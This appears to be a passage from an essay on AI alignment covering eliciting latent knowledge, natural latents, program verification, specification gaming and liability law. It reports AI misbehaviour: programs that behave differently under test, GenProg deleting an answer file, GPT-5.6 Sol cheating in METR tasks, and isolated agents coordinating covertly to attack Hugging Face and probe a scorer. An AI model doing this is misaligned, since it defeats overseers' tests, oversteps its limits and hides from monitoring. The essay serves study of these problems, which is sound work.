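De Blanc could write out both models as tables of numbers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered the harder case in which an AI has learned its model and people cannot read it. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, a sub-problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls ontology identification.

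Christiano and his colleagues give the example of an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part, the predictor, uses the camera's video so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. But a plan could also produce a video that looks good by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent what the plan does to the camera. The researchers wanted to train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

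People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two different reporters would do equally well on those:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's description of the situation into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at every position in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's position and chooses the term that fits.
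- The **human simulator** works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Their answers differ only when a plan would deceive people, which is when people need the reporter. Errors in the training answers make the problem worse, because the human simulator scores better by reproducing them.

It is hard to find a training rule that favours the direct translator. One idea is to prefer simple reporters. But this may rule out the direct translator, which might have to be complex to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor, according to a comment in *implications of automated ontology identification*, an online discussion. Another idea is to reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, since the human simulator responds only to the video and the plan. But *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposed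 solutions, describes a reporter that defeats this rule. It uses the predictor's state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, then describes that situation.

Christiano and his colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal with a single plausible failure. They did not show that training usually produces a human simulator, and they wrote that it is not obvious whether training would find that or the direct translator. If trained models tend to use nearly the same concepts as people, the direct translator may be simple, and the problem may be less severe in practice.

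### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which one agent's concept must have a translation into another's. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. For example, the temperature of a gas is a latent if the observations are the states of its particles.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

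- **Mediation:** For anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** Each part determines Λ without the other, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature from either of two distant regions, and once you know it, measuring one region gives you almost no further information about the other.

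The theorem assumes that Bob's latent also meets the mediation condition. It states that Alice can be sure of calculating her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The proof is short:

1. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and fix the value of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. By redundancy, those two quantities are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's value fixes Alice's latent.
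3. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since nobody learns anything more from X₁ after they know it. Alice's latent must then follow from X₁ alone.
4. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also follow from X₂ alone. Together these are the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches usually have the same majority, heads or tails. Someone who has seen only one batch is left with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the majority.

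In de Blanc's temperature example, if a quantum model correctly predicts two distant regions of the gas and fully explains the connection between them, the theorem implies that one can calculate the temperature from the model, at least approximately. The goal could then survive the change of model, although someone would still have to find the calculation.

Wentworth and Lorell also expect, but do not prove, that many different minds will tend to form natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the parts, so a system with limited capacity has reason to use it. They argue that babies must already have most of a concept before they hear the word for it, because babies learn words from a handful of examples. They also cite evidence that neural networks contain concepts people recognise, and that different networks develop largely similar internal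 representations.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes the related argument that semantic structure stays the same across modalities, such as words and images. It suggests that if the arrangement of words inside a language model matches the arrangement of things in people's minds, this would be a compelling solution to Harnad's problem.

But a matching structure does not always determine what the symbols stand for. In the network that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, every sum still comes out right if every number is replaced with its negative, so that 5 becomes 108 and 10 becomes 103. The structure of addition fits both readings, and only the network's inputs and outputs show which number a pattern represents. Networks trained on that task also do not always develop the same method, and small language models formed general symbols for roles only when their training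 data were varied enough. Convergence seems to depend a good deal on the task and the data.

The theorem is limited because many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts always agree on some quantity and are otherwise independent. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, and different divisions can give different concepts. For example, the natural latent is a child's guardian if the parts are school and hospital forms that both name whoever is legally responsible for the child, but it is the child's parent if the parts are two independent DNA tests.

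The vault has a similar problem. Two cameras pointed at the pedestal can both show whether something that looks like a diamond is there, but if a good enough replica exists, neither can show whether the diamond is real. "The diamond is real" therefore fails the redundancy condition for the camera views, so the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find it in the predictor's model. Adding tests of the stone's hardness and chemical composition might make "the diamond is real" natural, as long as the AI cannot interfere with those tests as well.

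## The gap between specification and intention, and who answers for it

People who approve a plan because the camera will show a diamond have checked for a picture of a diamond, although they want the diamond itself. Much simpler programs can have the same fault, like the sorting program that always returns an empty list. The newsletter Computer Things explains that people easily confuse two senses of "correct". A program can be correct because it meets its specification, or in the ordinary sense that it has no bugs, where a bug is anything that makes someone complain that the program isn't working properly.

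### The range of acceptable results

Minsky argued that vague ideas needn't keep people from programming, because they would still accept any of a range of results. He was answering the argument that every program does something definite, and so can't do what people want if they have nothing definite in mind. But he conceded that it may be very hard to make a program's behaviour cover exactly the range they would accept, and he compared the computer to a violin, which sounds terrible in the hands of a beginner.

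A specification matches a person's intention only if it allows exactly the results that the person would accept. If it allows any others, a program can meet the specification and still be useless. A specification can also be too strict and rule out results that the person would have liked.

Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, shows how a program can meet its specification without doing what its programmer intended. In his example, the specification requires a program to take a number C and produce two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves a program correct, tries it on 14 hoping for 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. They add the condition that neither number may be 1, and the next program returns −1 and −14. Banning negative numbers would still allow 0.5 and 28. Allowing only whole numbers above 1 forces the right answer for 14, but then no program can meet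 the specification for 13, which is prime.

Smith's other example is a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. A cold plastic bag might satisfy the contract, and so might a machine that flings things across the kitchen when someone opens the door. But a good refrigerator would violate the contract as soon as a customer unplugged it or put a working toaster inside. The buyer relies on hundreds of properties that the contract does not mention, and on assumptions about how people will use the refrigerator.

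A specification can exactly match the intention when the purpose concerns only the output and people can state precisely which outputs they would accept. Anyone who asks for a greatest common divisor wants exactly "the largest whole number that divides both inputs", at least if they don't mind how long the answer takes. A vague range has no exact boundary, so no precise specification can match it. However, people often don't need S = W. It is enough that S lies inside W and contains something a program can achieve. The refrigerator buyer could name one existing model that has worked well in similar kitchens, though this would exclude every better one.

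### What a proof of correctness leaves out

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of missiles on their way from the Soviet Union. The people who assessed the report thought an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen, and it was reflecting the radar signals. Smith used this case to argue that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm:

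1. Programmers cannot put the whole world into a computer, so they work with a simplified model of it.
2. They write both the program and the specification in terms of this model.
3. A proof of correctness establishes that anything that obeys the program also satisfies the specification.
4. So the proof does not establish that the model fits the world.

If the designers had not thought of the moon when they wrote the program, they would probably have left it out of the specification too, and the proof would have succeeded anyway. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He still thought proofs were useful, because people who try to construct one have to make their model explicit and often find mistakes.

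Simulations have the same limit because they run the program against the model. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal could pass any number of simulated rush hours and still fail to detect a bicycle, which contains too little iron. A test at a real junction would quickly reveal the problem. Smith worried most about systems that nobody could test in this way, such as the missile defences the United States was then planning.

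He also doubted that "the intention" always refers to one thing. The people want peace, the president thinks that requires a strong defence, and the defence department thinks that requires nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without doing anything the people wanted.

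### Fetzer's stronger claim

De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) had begun the attack on program verification. They opened with a challenge from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how someone offering a precise definition of correctness would show that it was the same as his own vague idea. Their main argument, as Barwise later summarised it, was social: mathematicians come to trust a proof because other mathematicians read it and look for errors, and nobody wants to read a long, dull proof about a payroll program.

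The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, thought that this was the wrong reason for the right conclusion. He claimed that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility". The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviewed the dispute in 1989 and gave Fetzer's argument in a form that Fetzer largely accepted:

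1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee, by mathematics, how a program will perform.
2. Mathematics can give such guarantees about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs that physical machines execute.
3. So people have little to gain, and much to lose, from trying to guarantee the reliability of programs in this way.

Smith's argument is about whether a specification fits the world. Fetzer's applies even if the specification is perfect, because a computer is a physical object, and we can learn only from experience how physical objects behave.

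Ten verification researchers protested in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989) that nobody in their field promised absolute guarantees about hardware, and that Fetzer had therefore attacked a parody. Fetzer replied that his target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can be deduced from its text. A reader of Barwise's column pointed out that Hoare's full sentence includes the words "in any given environment", so Hoare had claimed less than the usual, shortened quotation suggests.

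Fetzer also mentioned cruise missiles that reprogram themselves on the way to their targets, and invited the ten researchers to fly along and verify the new code as it appeared. Later proofs about just-in-time compilers meet part of this challenge, because they cover machine code generated while the program runs.

Other critics disputed the second premise. Barwise quotes Bevier, Young and another Smith, who argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is small enough to ignore. They wrote that anyone who denied that such descriptions can be useful would have to give up physical science. Peter Ladkin (2019) gives a much shorter refutation in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a logical truth, such as "the program prints 7 or it does not",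 a single step of logic verifies any program on any machine. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but such a guarantee has no practical use.

Barwise concluded that program verification has the same standing as other applied mathematics. A theorem about a satellite's orbit is certain only for the model, and people trust it because the model has worked. He thought mathematical models of computers are better than most, because people built computers and understand them. Models of users and their surroundings are far worse, and he traced many bugs to situations no one had anticipated.

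This seems a fair verdict on Fetzer. A guarantee can be worth having without being certain, and failing hardware is not the usual reason software disappoints people. Smith's argument is more serious because it would still hold if every computer worked perfectly. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later took much the same position as Smith. The blogger egdaylight quotes a column in which she writes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

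John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, suggested writing two specifications for any program that affects the outside world, such as one that controls landings at an airport. The first covers the program's outputs, for example that it never clears an aircraft to land before the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors being accurate, the radios working, the pilots obeying and every aircraft using the system. McCarthy hoped people could prove that a program meeting the first specification also meets the second, given a theory of these outside conditions. The theory could still be wrong, but engineers would at least have its assumptions in writing and could check them one at a time.

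### Wishes, scores and surprises

Wiener had seen the same danger in stories about magic, where wishes tend to be granted literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after a factory machine kills his son. Wiener expected similar results in the real world wherever people describe their purpose to a machine incompletely and cannot intervene in time. A bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival if the rules of the game do not reflect the country's goals.

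The danger grows when a program searches for the best result instead of producing any result its specification allows. Suppose one in a million of the allowed results is unacceptable. A program that picks an allowed result at random will produce a bad one about once in a million runs, but a program that searches for the highest score will produce a bad one every time if a bad one scores highest. AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies the wording of its objective but defeats the purpose.

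Researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection ran into this gap long before language models existed. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues collected their stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In the 1990s, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl, and got tall, stiff ones that gained speed by falling over. In a game of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one program won by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed.

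The collection also contains a real case of the useless sorting program. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by trying out changes, had to fix a program that sorted lists. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so a version that returned an empty list passed. On another task, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the two matched.

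Charles Ofria was breeding self-copying programs and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately. Programs soon evolved that did not copy themselves when given the test inputs, but copied themselves quickly once back in the population. When he made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, some programs still got through the test by copying themselves faster only part of the time.

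Researchers chose these anecdotes because they were striking, so the anecdotes don't show how often such things happen. They do show that specification gaming requires neither intelligence nor any understanding of what people want, since mutation and selection have neither. In each case the researchers could work out what had happened, and they were usually somewhat embarrassed.

### Cheating by current models

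In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a usable result. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

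The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it had detected cheating. The trade publication R&D World gives the three figures:

| How the runs with cheating count | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating runs as failures may underrate the model, which might have solved the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes gives credit for answers nobody wants. Excluding them removes much of the data on the longest tasks, so the upper end of the interval rises to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

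OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication, which is a reason for some caution, although the finding is unflattering to the company. The detected rate of cheating also depends on how well METR can spot it, so better detection may explain part of the difference between models.

A more serious case followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. From the records, METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and much less to steal the answers.

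These cases differ in which of the four senses of "beyond the intention" they fit:

| Case | Unforeseen? | Unspecified? | Not understood? | Unwanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures fall over | yes | yes | no | yes |
| GenProg's sorting program returns an empty list | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ofria's programs stop copying during tests | yes | yes | no | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats in METR's tasks | the type no, the amount probably | partly, as some runs broke rules and others used loopholes | partly | yes |
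| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | yes | no, isolation ruled it out | partly | yes |

In the older cases, programs exploited gaps in the specification. In the recent ones, people had ruled out at least some of the behaviour in writing, but the scoring system did not always enforce those rules. The agents then had two specifications, a text and a scorer, and the scorer determined success. The agent that removed the markers for hallucination in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments had also raised its score in a way its designers did not want.

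The entry in the understanding column is "Partly" because METR's evidence was the models' written reasoning. METR reported what that reasoning suggested, but such reasoning is sometimes illegible, and a model's answer may not depend on all of it.

### Would a machine that understands the intention follow it?

GenProg had no information about what a sorting program is for, while a language model can explain it in detail. Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) defends a strong version of the hope that specification gaming will disappear once machines understand what people mean. The paper criticises stories in which a superintelligence carries out an instruction with disastrous results. In one, people tell it to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in reward. In another, it learns to treat smiling faces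 as a sign of happiness and fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles.

Bill Hibbard had already objected to the second story that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny drawing from a human face. Loosemore's argument is more general:

1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract terms may not refer to anything clear, its probabilities may be mistaken and it has to cut its searches short.
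2. If its programmers protest that a plan conflicts with what they meant, this is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. The machine in the stories ignores the protest, so it must treat its own conclusions as infallible.
4. A machine that knows it is fallible and treats itself as infallible contradicts itself, so the stories are incoherent.

Loosemore blamed the stories on an outdated picture of AI as a logic engine with one explicit goal. He pointed out that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of this type, while about seven billion people think by balancing many weak constraints at once. If someone did build one, he expected it to discover the contradiction and redesign itself to consider more of the context.

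Other writers on AI risk replied that the second step confuses a mistaken belief with a different goal. Suppose the machine's goal is a formula that measures dopamine. Even if it understands perfectly what its programmers meant by "pleasure" and can predict every word of their protest, the dopamine plan will still score highest by the formula. Checking its reasoning would reveal no error. Like the delivery program that had no reason to let anyone change its utility function, it would have no reason to replace the formula with what the programmers wanted.

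The problem is worse because programmers have to set the goal at the start, when the machine may be too limited to understand them, and becoming more intelligent later will not correct what they wrote. They could add an instruction to do what they mean, but they would have to turn that into code or training too, which could have its own gaps. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might alter their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore found this odd, since a machine that must consult its programmers before it acts would have to consult them before altering their brains.

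The two sides differ over what the goal refers to. Loosemore's conclusion follows if the goal is whatever the programmers meant by "pleasure", because their protests are then evidence about the goal. If the goal is a fixed formula, the protests have no bearing on what it is. Loosemore mostly assumes the first kind of goal rather than arguing for it, and he does not explain how programmers would produce one.

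Current systems provide some evidence for both sides. Language models are trained networks, which are closer to Loosemore's weak constraints than to a logic engine, and they usually interpret everyday instructions as people intend them. Anyone who asks one for two factors of 14 will almost certainly get 2 and 7. This would be hard to explain if intelligent machines were naturally literal-minded.

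But the cheating in METR's tests is hard to explain as misunderstanding. METR had already reported in June 2025 that earlier models that cheated could recognise that users did not want this behaviour, and disavowed it when asked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have worked hard to learn how the scorer worked, which would make little sense if they had been pursuing the purpose of the test. So current models can understand an intention without following it, as Loosemore's critics said, at least when their training and tasks centre on a score. These failures are mostly narrow, though, and the same models accept correction in ordinary conversation, unlike the machines in the stories.

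### The responsibility gap

Smith observed that people do not rely on instructions alone when they deal with one another. An army expects a soldier to obey orders, but a court martial can punish one who obeys an order to murder civilians. People expect the soldier to notice when an instruction no longer fits the situation, and to answer for the result. When a machine carries out the instruction, people have to decide who else should answer for the result.

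In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for machines that learn, the answer may be nobody. In outline, his argument is:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. When a machine changes its own rules as it learns in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
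3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does as a result of this learning.
4. The machine is not the sort of thing that can be responsible either.

Matthias did not think that society could do without such machines, so he believed that it would have to face the gap.

Most people who deny the gap reject the first premise as too strict. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict whether it will bite a child, or which one, but people blame him for taking the risk. Similarly, a company that sells a robot mower that learns may not foresee that it will take a particular shortcut across a footpath, but it does foresee that the mower will change its behaviour, because it sells that as a feature. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that any gap would result from how people choose to assign responsibility, not from the technology, so people can avoid one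 by choosing differently.

This reply works less well when even great care would not have revealed the risk. Blaming anyone then seems unfair, yet the injured person still has medical bills. Some philosophers would fill the gap by agreement. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, writing about military robots, proposed in 2015 that a high-ranking person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. The verification researchers who wrote against Fetzer had a similar ideal, of developers willing to "stand before the public and take responsibility" for their systems. Someone who accepts responsibility in advance has a strong reason to demand more testing, but holding them to it will look like scapegoating if they had no real power to stop the machine's use.

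The law can also make someone pay without blaming them. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) point out that "responsibility" covers several things, including deserving blame, owing people an explanation and having a duty to prevent harm. A manufacturer can pay compensation without explaining what the machine did, and an explanation may be impossible if nobody understands the behaviour.

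### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, manufacturers are liable for defective products even when they are not at fault, and Directive 2024/2853 explicitly extends this rule to software. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older products. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

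A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. For this kind of harm, European law therefore rejects Matthias's inference that nobody is responsible for behaviour that nobody could predict.

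Suppose a company sells a robot mower in March 2027. By the summer of 2028 the mower has learned to cut across a footpath, and it injures a neighbour. Under the old rules, the company could have escaped liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the mower. Under the new rules, it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software still within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which most makers of connected products have. Under the preamble, a product that learning has substantially changed counts as newly placed on the market at the time of the change.

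The neighbour might find it almost impossible to prove what went wrong inside a trained network. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the neighbour shows that the claim is probably true.

The company's one remaining defence based on foresight is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that its own engineers were surprised is not enough, because the standard is what anyone could have known. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. After years of published reports about systems that exploit their objectives, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that nobody could have known of the general risk, though it might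 still argue this about a particular defect.

The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data, except data used even partly for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, and it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a company whose systems were attacked by someone else's agents, as Hugging Face's were, would have to rely on other law.
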